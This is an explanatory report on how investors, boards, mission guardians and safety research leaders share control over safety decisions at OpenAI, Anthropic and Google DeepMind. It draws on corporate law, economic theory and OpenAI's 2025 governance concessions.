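# Who sets the safety agenda in AI companies: investors, boards and research leaders

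## Who finances, governs and runs an AI company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. All three say they build AI to benefit humanity, and all three employ researchers who study how the systems could do serious harm through misuse or unintended behavior. That research requires money and computing power, and its results sometimes give a reason to hold a product back. Each company therefore has to set a safety agenda, which covers what safety research it does, the staff and computing power this research gets, and the conditions a model must meet before the company uses or releases it.

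Training and running large models requires data centres full of specialised chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside capital to pay for them. Funding dependence is the need for money or computing power that outsiders can withhold, delay or attach conditions to. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to filings cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), which compares the three companies' legal forms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's cash at $131 billion, far less than its roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

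Lévesque concludes that all three companies, whatever their legal form, resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. This conclusion is about whole companies and leaves open who inside them makes the choice and which choices those people can make.

### Four groups

Investors and suppliers provide the money and computing power that an AI company's directors and managers use. Anthropic's backers include venture capital firms, the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, the chip maker Nvidia, and the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power. A venture fund mostly wants its shares to rise in value. A cloud company also wants a large customer for its data centres and good models to sell to its own clients. Investors can refuse to join the next funding round. A supplier can go further and withhold computing power. Confino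 (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, judged this to be Microsoft's strongest source of leverage over OpenAI.

The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves or rejects the largest decisions. In an ordinary company the stockholders elect the directors, who therefore have good reason to care about returns. But a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe people with such powers as "self-appointed" mission guardians. A mission guardian is a person or body with power to put a company's stated mission ahead of investors' returns.

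Chief executives run the company between board meetings. They usually want it to stay at the front of the field, whether for profit, for influence over how the technology develops, or because they think a rival would handle it worse. They allocate the budget and set the schedule, so they can deny a team staff and chips. They also control much of what the board hears. According to Fortune (2026), former OpenAI directors testified that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had misled them.

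Safety research leaders are the senior researchers who direct work on alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), evaluation and risk. They want staff, computing power and enough time to test a model before release. They can withhold their labour and their endorsement. Each of them can resign only once, and a resignation hurts the company most when the person is hard to replace and others are likely to follow.

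The four groups overlap. When Anthropic's shares began trading, the co-founders at the ceremony included its chief executive, chief compute officer, chief science officer and head of research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to a photograph caption in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). These founders are also managers and, in some cases, research leaders, so "management" versus "the safety team" may poorly describe how Anthropic makes decisions. At Google DeepMind, one owner is both investor and supplier.

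### The parts of a safety agenda

It helps to split the agenda into separate decisions, because a different person may control each.

Research leaders tend to have the most say over which topics a team studies, such as deception by models or the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The chief executive controls the budget, and therefore how many people research leaders can hire. Safety experiments run on the same chips that train the next model and serve paying customers, so giving computing power to one use takes it from another. Whoever schedules the chips can therefore slow a project without objecting to it.

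The safety agenda also includes release thresholds, the test results at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Companies publish these thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers may draft the thresholds and run the tests, while an executive or a board committee decides how to respond to the results. The last part of the agenda is deciding what research to publish. A paper on a model's failures may help other laboratories fix the same fault, but it may also embarrass the company or reveal a method, so lawyers and communications staff who had no part in the research become involved.

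A company can truthfully say that its safety researchers choose their own projects even if it gives them too few chips to finish any. A claim that investors or the board "control safety" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part they control.

### What investors get for their money

Equity is ownership in a company, divided into shares. A share entitles its holder to a fraction of the company's value and, usually, to a vote in electing directors, but companies can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling stock to the public, describes one class of ordinary share with a vote and an otherwise identical class without one, held by "primarily strategic business partners". Preferred stock, which many private investors buy, is typically paid out before ordinary shares if the company is sold or wound up, and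 it can also come without a vote.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Until then, the lender is a creditor and has no stockholder's vote. Amazon put about $8 billion into Anthropic in instalments from 2023. Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that by April 2026 Amazon valued its holdings at $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock. Conversion can shift control of a company. At MPower Financing, a student lender with no connection to AI, two funds held 25.5% of the common stock and about $109 million of debt. A rescue deal in 2025 allowed them to convert that debt, which would raise their stake to roughly 85%. The deal also gave them seven board seats and required their consent for mergers, new borrowing and changes of management.

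Investors can pay in stages. Nolan wrote that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion due immediately and the other $30 billion dependent on milestones. A contract also caps Google's stake at 15%. Staged payment gives even an investor without a vote some influence, because managers know what they must achieve to get the next instalment.

Some investment comes as cloud credits, which are an allowance of computing time on the investor's machines. In other cases the investor pays cash and the AI company promises to spend heavily on the investor's cloud. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon's chips and data centres. Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* describes this kind of arrangement as "circular spending" because the money returns to the firm that invested it. The difference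 matters to safety researchers because cash can pay their salaries, while credits cover only computing from that investor.

A board observer attends directors' meetings and reads their papers but has no vote. An observer seat gives an investor early warning and a chance to object. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023 but had neither a director nor an observer on the board. Its chief executive learned of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did.

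Contracts may give investors rights that shares do not carry. The US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, examined Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It reported that the cloud companies had obtained certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, in addition to equity and a share of revenue.

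### Nonprofit control and the public benefit corporation

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must pursue its stated purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general, not an investor, can normally take them to court if they don't. When a nonprofit controls a profit-making company, it has the right to choose that company's directors. Investors may therefore own most of the company's value and still be unable to replace its board.

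In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors' decisions must ultimately serve stockholder value. A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic told prospective stockholders that its charter commits it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

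Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under the statute's express terms, directors owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit, so someone harmed by an AI system cannot sue under it. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion, a stake that very few investors could have assembled. Since the company listed, $2 million worth of shares has been enough.

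More people can now bring a case, but winning one looks hard because the Delaware Code treats directors as having met their duty if a decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and its Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of such corporations' directors on 29 July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

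That case was about MPower's rescue deal. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and demanded a vote. The chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended holding one, but the directors' committee went ahead with the deal without it. The court dismissed the suit. It suggested that plaintiffs must show that directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests, but the complaint had attacked only the search for a better price. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, warn against reading too much into the ruling, because the complaint was thin and a higher court might yet review the decision.

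Even so, the case shows how much discretion directors have. A board could use it to delay a profitable model on safety grounds despite investors' protests, but MPower's directors used it to accept a deal that could give the company to two lenders. Public benefit corporation status permits a board to put safety first but does little to make it do so. A company can also give up that status, and since 2020 the statute has not required a supermajority of stockholders to approve the change to an ordinary corporation.

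### From 2015 to 2026

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind. OpenAI lost an important source of money when Musk left its board in 2018, and in 2019 it set up a commercial arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that capped investors' profits (Allyn, 2023, *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Microsoft raised its commitment to OpenAI to $13 billion. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and on 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk in a lawsuit over the company, Fortune reported. Anthropic filed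 confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 and publicly on 26 October. It began trading on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, having raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders rarely see safety decisions being made, so they have to infer from indirect evidence who controls those decisions. Economic and legal theory predicts which way dependence on funding should push a company, but seldom how far, and it can leave out the convictions of particular people.

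Governing documents establish formal authority, the right to decide under law, charter or contract, but they do not show whether anyone uses that right. Real authority, meaning effective influence over decisions, may lie with someone the charter does not mention. Companies also write documents with their readers in mind. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's registration statement as playing down, for the benefit of investors, how much the company would give up for safety. Financing agreements would show what suppliers can demand, but the parties keep most of them secret, and even the FTC's account is heavily redacted, as Thurrott notes in *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups*.

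The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 offers the best view so far of these powers in open conflict, but it is a single case in which several pressures acted at once. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits Altman's return to both Microsoft and the staff, and there is no way to test whether either alone would have been enough. A fight over the chief executive's job also reveals little about who allocates chips in an ordinary month.

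Records and insiders' accounts of safety teams are the closest evidence of daily practice, but people who leave are not a random sample of staff. Those who resign in protest have more reason to speak than contented colleagues, and those who stay may hold valuable stock or owe the company confidentiality. Release decisions are easier to date and check, but this evidence is also skewed because launches are public and delays may leave no trace. A company that announces a delay chooses which reason to give. Anyone can compare old and new versions of a written safety promise to see what changed and when, but the comparison doesn't show who wanted the change or whether the company had been keeping the promise.

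## What theory predicts about funding and control

Economists studied versions of these questions long before AI companies existed, in work on boards and managers, entrepreneurs and lenders, and governments and citizens. Their models, which don't cover safety research, explain how people with a legal right to decide can end up approving other people's choices, and how an outsider without a vote can end up making the decision.

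### How a board loses control of its own decisions

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) traces the gap between formal and real authority to information. In its model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the managers below it, must pick one of several projects, and at first neither knows which are good. The principal finds out with probability E and the agent with probability e, and both probabilities rise with effort. Each has a favourite project, and α measures how well the agent's favourite serves the principal. In the simplest version, α is the chance that both have the same favourite.

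A principal who is informed picks her own favourite and overrules the agent if necessary. If only the agent is informed, she does better to approve his proposal than to choose blindly. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

where B is the value to her of her favourite project. Suppose that E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The board then makes its own choice 20% of the time and approves the managers' proposal 72% of the time. Half of those approvals, 36% of all cases, go to projects that a better-informed board would have turned down for another. The board keeps every one of its legal powers throughout.

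Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that make a principal less likely to be informed about a decision. A principal with too many matters to oversee learns little about each. When several owners share the gains from supervision, each may leave the work to the others. When a decision is urgent, the principal has little time to investigate and is more likely to approve what she receives. A part-time board that sees safety test results a few days before a launch is in roughly this position.

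Stronger formal powers can make the problem worse. An agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's has a reason to withhold information that would help her investigate, since she might use it to overrule him. A safety committee that relies on managers for information may therefore be told less once it can block their plans, unless it has its own evaluators.

The model also helps to explain which parts of a safety agenda researchers control. Aghion and Tirole expect a principal to delegate decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to the principal, and to keep those that affect the whole organisation. The choice of research topics matters a lot to researchers and little to a chief executive, so she would delegate it. She would keep decisions about releases, which affect the whole company. Freedom over research topics is therefore weak evidence of influence over safety, because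 a chief executive with other priorities would grant that freedom first.

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. This assumption fits AI badly, since a dangerous release could do so. In a footnote, they add that when some projects would do harm, the principal can refuse approval until the agent provides verifiable evidence that rules those projects out. Release thresholds could work this way. Directors who can't judge a model themselves can still require it to pass a test, though this protects them only against dangers the test can detect.

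### Gaps in contracts and the next payment

Investors and founders cannot write a contract that covers everything a future AI system might do. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recounts the model of such incomplete contracts that he and Philippe Aghion published in 1992. In the model, an entrepreneur needs money from an investor who wants only financial returns. The entrepreneur also wants "private benefits", meaning anything she values that brings the investor no money. In an AI company, the mission can be one of these benefits. Whoever has control decides what the contract left open, so control matters most in situations that nobody foresaw.

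Aghion and Bolton's solution is for the entrepreneur to keep control when the business is doing well and for the investor to take over when it is doing badly. Ordinary debt has this effect, because a lender gains control when the borrower defaults. Venture capital contracts can shift control in stages, and Bolton cites a 2003 study by Kaplan and Strömberg that found clauses in such contracts consistent with the model.

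If a board halts a profitable AI model for safety reasons, revenue falls, and falling revenue gives investors control. A long halt may therefore trigger the transfer of power that ends it. In the theoretical model, however, an entrepreneur can save money and later use it to persuade a controlling investor to choose the option the entrepreneur prefers. An AI company with large cash reserves could similarly compensate its backers for a delay.

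Bolton also describes an earlier version of the model, in which the entrepreneur and the financier had the same goals but the entrepreneur was more optimistic about risky investments. Other economists advised the pair to drop this, and they switched to private benefits. The earlier version may suit AI better, because an investor and a safety-minded director can both want to avoid a disaster but disagree about how likely it is. In AI, though, the optimist may often be the investor. Bolton calls the published model's notion of private benefits somewhat vague and says finance officers have made little use of this kind of theory. The model indicates the direction in which funding pushes a company, but not how strongly.

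An investor or supplier can also apply pressure without taking control. In what economists call hold-up, one side makes an investment that would be worth much less with any other partner, and the other side then threatens to walk away unless it gets better terms. A laboratory that has fitted its software to one supplier's chips cannot quickly switch to another's. If its money arrives in instalments, the investor can threaten to withhold the next one. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss's point that venture funds could use staged financing, and technology partners could use their influence, to make safety a lower priority at a start-up.

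A contract can limit hold-up by making payments compulsory, but it rarely covers the extra capacity or further funding round that a growing laboratory will want next year. Hold-up is also hard to document because nobody needs to state the threat aloud. A cloud company that has built data centres for one customer, and owns part of that customer, would itself lose heavily by carrying out the threat. The side that could more easily replace the other has the advantage.

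### How safety can lose without an opponent

Safety work can give way even when everyone values it, whereas hold-up requires someone who wants it to give way. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. An employee with several tasks and limited attention will neglect some of them if her employer rewards only the one that is easy to measure. Teachers are the usual example, since those paid for test scores may spend less time on curiosity or clear thinking. An employer who cares about all the tasks may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even when one of them can be measured well.

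AI companies can measure revenue, users and benchmark scores every day. It is much harder to measure whether a model would deceive its developers in some rare situation, and a year of good work on that question may produce no number. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is easy to report, so even within a safety team, work that improves this figure may displace work on dangers with no agreed test.

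Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests giving hard-to-measure tasks to separate people with weak financial incentives. A safety team with no sales targets fits that description and lets its researchers focus on safety. But somebody must still divide computing chips between this team and the product teams. That person usually owns shares whose value depends on sales, so the conflict between safety and sales moves from the researchers to them.

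A company may also have good reasons to make a safety promise and, later, good reasons to break it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called such plans inconsistent, and economists now call the problem time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build flood defences there. People expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then builds the defences. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem surprisingly arises even without a greedy ruler or conflict between citizens, in a society of identical households.

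Suppose an AI company promises to pause if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. The promise attracts careful researchers and reassures regulators, and it doesn't yet constrain the company. Two years later, when a model shows the ability, the company has already had much of the benefit of its promise and paid for the training, and a rival is about to launch. Managers who meant what they promised may sincerely conclude that a pause would now do more harm than good. A broken promise is therefore poor evidence that the people who made it were lying.

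Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow and hard to change, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. A company can also hand the decision to people who lose nothing by keeping the promise, which is one argument for mission guardians. The guardians must still decide whether a halt would last.

### When a halt is worth attempting

The following example is an original illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of these papers. A board is considering whether to halt a release. V is the harm averted if the halt holds, p is the chance that it holds, and L is the loss to the mission if it fails because someone replaces the board or the company collapses. Compared with releasing the model on schedule, halting pays only if

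pV > (1 − p)L.

This is equivalent to p > L/(V + L). If V is 60 and L is 40, the chance that the halt holds must be above 40%.

It could end if the company runs out of money, its supplier cuts off computing power, or its staff leave. If these risks are independent, p, the chance of surviving all three, is the product of the chances of surviving each.

| Company | Money lasts | Computing continues | Staff stay | p | pV | (1 − p)L | Does halting pay? |
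|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little cash, one supplier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 12.6 | 31.6 | No |
| Large cash reserves, one supplier | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 22.7 | 24.9 | No |
| Large cash reserves, replaceable supplier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 34.0 | 17.3 | Yes |
| The same, with staff about to sell valuable shares | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 19.4 | 27.0 | No |

Having cash nearly doubles the second company's chance of a successful halt, but the chance is still slightly too low to make halting worthwhile. Halting becomes worthwhile when the company can replace its supplier. In the last row, employees expect to sell shares soon at a high price, and a halt threatens the sale. If the company would keep its staff in only 40% of such halts, p, the chance of success, can't exceed 0.4 however much cash it has. One pressure can also strengthen another. For example, Microsoft's job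 offers to OpenAI's employees in November 2023 made their threat to leave far more credible.

All four boards could have the same legal right to order a halt, but that right wouldn't provide money for salaries or a supply of chips. In three of the four companies, even directors who cared only about the mission would leave the veto unused, and managers who made the same calculation would have no reason to fear it. Directors in the third company would use the veto, but they might never have to, because managers who expect a veto won't propose the dangerous release. An outsider would then see four boards that had never blocked anything. Law can change p directly, for instance by preventing investors from dismissing the directors, but that removes only one of the ways a halt can fail.

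Boards need less strength to make smaller interventions. Suppose a two-week delay to add a safeguard averts harm worth 20 and puts only 5 at risk. The delay is worth requesting whenever p exceeds 20%, so even the weakest board in the table should request it. This suggests that dependent companies will delay releases and add safeguards fairly often, but will very rarely cancel releases.

The value of a halt also depends on what rivals do. If a competitor will launch an equally dangerous model next month, the halt might avert harm worth only 15. The board would then need a 73% chance of success, which none of the four has. Fried and Reiter similarly argue of guardians in general that one or two guarded companies do society little good if unguarded ones rush to take the opportunities they give up.

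Directors must guess all three quantities, which weakens this reasoning because their guesses can be self-serving. For example, a board can raise its estimate of L by arguing that if its members are replaced, nobody will be left to protect the mission, and it can make that argument against any proposed halt.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little, because the company needs its investors, partners, founders and shareholding staff. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter added that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them for poor judgment, and no bonus scheme can reward success at something as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore both hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this result "double trouble", and their main example is an ice cream maker.

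The consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to an 11-seat board with nine independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. By the board's account, its objections in 2008 led Unilever to drop a plan to close a factory in Vermont.

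On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The independent directors objected to sales in territories Israel controlled beyond its 1967 borders, and acted against Unilever's wishes. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock.

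After the directors tried to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories, Unilever made the licensee there the permanent owner of the sales rights in June 2022. The directors sued Unilever that July, settled in December and sued again in 2024. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025. The new parent company imposed a nine-year term limit that made the board's chair and two other directors ineligible, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging both changes in court.

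Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the board dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety, and most of the directors lost their seats. In terms of the inequality, both boards acted when p was low and then suffered L. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

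Fried and Reiter prefer a "kill switch", such as Anthropic's provision allowing a large enough majority of stockholders to override its trustees. Guardians who know that investors can remove them will avoid provoking investors too far, and investors will be more willing to fund the company. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger, because most would not want to and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention.

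This last step is the least convincing part of the argument because it requires investors to recognise the danger. They probably will when the evidence is overwhelming, but then almost any board would stop the release. Guardians matter most when the evidence is disputed and the model is profitable, and the switch then leaves the final judgment with people who stand to lose money from a halt. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch reduces the guardians' ability to protect society. Their argument is strongest as an explanation of which guardians investors will tolerate.

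The evidence covers three companies, and investors had no way to remove the guardians at only two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Fried and Reiter leave out firms such as the chocolate maker Hershey because the trust that controls it needs the company's profits to support a school and so has little reason to fight investors. The distinction is sensible, but two cases cannot show how often guardians fail.

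Each outcome also has other possible causes. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the boycott announcement, and news coverage linked the fall in its shares to rising commodity costs. The spin-off covered all of Unilever's ice cream, including Magnum, a bigger brand than Ben & Jerry's. The directors also won concessions in the 2022 settlement. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond collective, although the two sides later disputed whether it had kept these promises. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical social mission. If so, these guardians had replaced their mission, which is a different failure from pursuing it badly. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the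 disputes in the paper.

At OpenAI, a better-prepared board with the same powers might have prevailed, and the researchers who later left might have founded companies anyway. Fried and Reiter say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a public breakdown. They list its youth, its particular leaders and the limited powers of its trustees as possible explanations other than the kill switch. These doubts don't undermine the narrower claim that guardians who act without enough support can leave their mission worse off than if they had waited.

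Ilya Sutskever, who as an OpenAI director took part in removing Altman and then signed the staff letter demanding his return, later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, founded Thinking Machines. Gioino reports that neither company adopted guardians. The founders may have concluded that guardians don't work, or they may have trusted their own judgment and seen little reason to create a body that could overrule them. Investors may also have preferred a simpler structure. These choices fit Fried and Reiter's prediction that few companies will voluntarily adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove, but they provide little evidence about whether such guardians make AI safer.

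### Investors who want safety, researchers who want returns

Safety sometimes protects investors' money, though most of this reasoning treats it as a cost to them. OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence, and any damages would reduce the value of its owners' stakes. Aghion and Tirole note growing support among legal specialists for holding parent companies, directors and creditors more liable when they oversee few enough activities to supervise them properly. Such a rule would give a laboratory's largest backers a reason to ask about its tests.

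However, liability is limited because stockholders can normally lose no more than their shares. They lose the same amount whether a catastrophe just bankrupts the company or does a hundred times more damage than it could pay for. Lawsuits therefore encourage investors to care about frequent harms that a court can trace to a product, but do much less to encourage research into rare disasters.

Damage to a company's reputation hurts it sooner than legal action does. Unilever's trouble began within days of an announcement by a small subsidiary, and a serious AI accident could drive away customers and recruits just as quickly. Investors who fear this will want safeguards against embarrassing failures, but they may also want the company to keep quiet about any it finds.

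Investors with diversified holdings also have reason to care about how an AI accident would affect their other investments. A pension fund might have 1% of its money in an AI company and 99% in the rest of the economy. If a hasty release would raise the AI company's value by 20%, it would add 0.2% to the fund. But if the release also carries a 1% chance of an accident that cuts the value of everything else by 30%, the fund's expected loss is about 0.3%, so it should oppose the release. A venture fund with half its money in the AI company should support the release, because it would gain 10%.

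The pension fund's answer depends on the invented 1% chance of an accident. At 0.1% it would favour the release, so disagreement about probabilities still matters. Small investors also have little reason to investigate, because each would bear the whole cost of its research and share the benefit with every other owner. The investors with the most influence over a young company tend to have large stakes in it, and for a venture fund or a founder that stake may be most of what they own.

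Researchers have commercial interests too. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review describing employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission. A safety researcher whose shares would pay for a house could lose money from a halt, whatever she thinks of the model.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, financial incentives increase an agent's real authority, partly because he works harder to find good projects and partly because the principal trusts his motives more and checks him less. If the incentives are strong enough, he recommends the principal's preferred project instead of his own. Shares might therefore make a chief executive more willing to listen to a research leader, but give her less reason to disagree. They also make dissent easier to interpret, because a researcher who gives up valuable shares to resign in protest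 shows that she is willing to lose money over her objection.

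## What OpenAI's governing documents provide

OpenAI depends heavily on outside money, but its governing documents give considerable formal authority to the people charged with protecting its mission. The nonprofit appoints the commercial company's directors, and one of the nonprofit's committees can stop a model's release. The nonprofit has kept control through two changes of legal form, although OpenAI originally planned for the second to end that control.

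### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

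When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, its agreement with investors put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI also warned them in the agreement that the company might never make a profit, and that they would be wise to regard their money as something like a donation. An investor who had signed this could hardly complain later that the board had put safety first, but could still decline to put in more money.

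In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October and hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser. By her department's account, she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, now called OpenAI Group.

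The two states allowed this recapitalisation, a reorganisation of ownership, in late October 2025 after obtaining 20 concessions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft's stake was about 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The recapitalisation also removed the cap on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, considers the restructuring a major loss for the public but acknowledges that the nonprofit kept its responsibility for safety.

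OpenAI has had three legal forms, so its history can test Lévesque's argument that AI companies converge on commercial goals whatever their legal form. Each change let investors earn more, which fits the argument. The history of who controls the company fits less well, because OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control and two public officials with no seat on its board persuaded it not to. A legal form may have little effect by itself but still matter if someone outside the company has the right to defend it.

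### Who appoints and removes the directors

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which took effect that October, contains OpenAI's promises to California, and Delaware obtained most of the same terms. The Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors while the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so it is unclear whether anyone else can remove them too. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

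The Foundation's control rests on these shares, so it doesn't shrink when OpenAI sells ordinary stock. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares. Even with a 2% stake, the Foundation would still appoint every director. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote for directors.

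The Foundation's stake also gives it a financial interest. If cancelling a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would have roughly $19 billion less to spend on curing diseases and its other charitable work. Its directors could sincerely count that as a loss to the mission, even though they would not have received any of the money themselves.

### Deciding on the mission alone

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance stockholders' returns against other interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Not For Private Gain regards this requirement as the most important of the 20 concessions.

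But the rule refers to the mission, not to safety. Directors may not argue that a delay would cost stockholders money, but they may argue that it would let a less careful rival take the lead or leave OpenAI without enough money for its safety research, because both affect whether AGI benefits humanity. Directors can therefore present a commercial reason as a reason about the mission, and a court would find it hard to tell which had motivated the board.

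OpenAI has also not published which decisions it counts as safety and security issues. Releasing a model that could help someone attack a power grid must count. How many evaluators OpenAI hires, or how it divides chips between safety researchers and product teams, might not. If those decisions don't count, the directors can weigh them against profit in the ordinary way, and the strict rule covers release thresholds but not the budget needed to test models well against them.

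### What the Safety and Security Committee may order

When the board created this committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee later. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman left the committee that September. A board resolution of 15 September set out the committee's present authority, and Kolter became chair.

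The agreement with the California Attorney General keeps the committee inside the Foundation and confirms that it can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even when a model has passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework. In an interview published in Fortune (2025), Kolter described its remit as covering widely used chatbots as well as existential dangers.

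OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California was to receive a copy, but the public has not seen it, so it is unclear whether a release requires the committee's approval or the committee has only a power to halt it. The difference matters because the members are part-time directors who will sometimes be slow or unsure. If they have only a power to halt, a model could be released while they are still deciding, whereas an approval requirement would delay it until they agreed.

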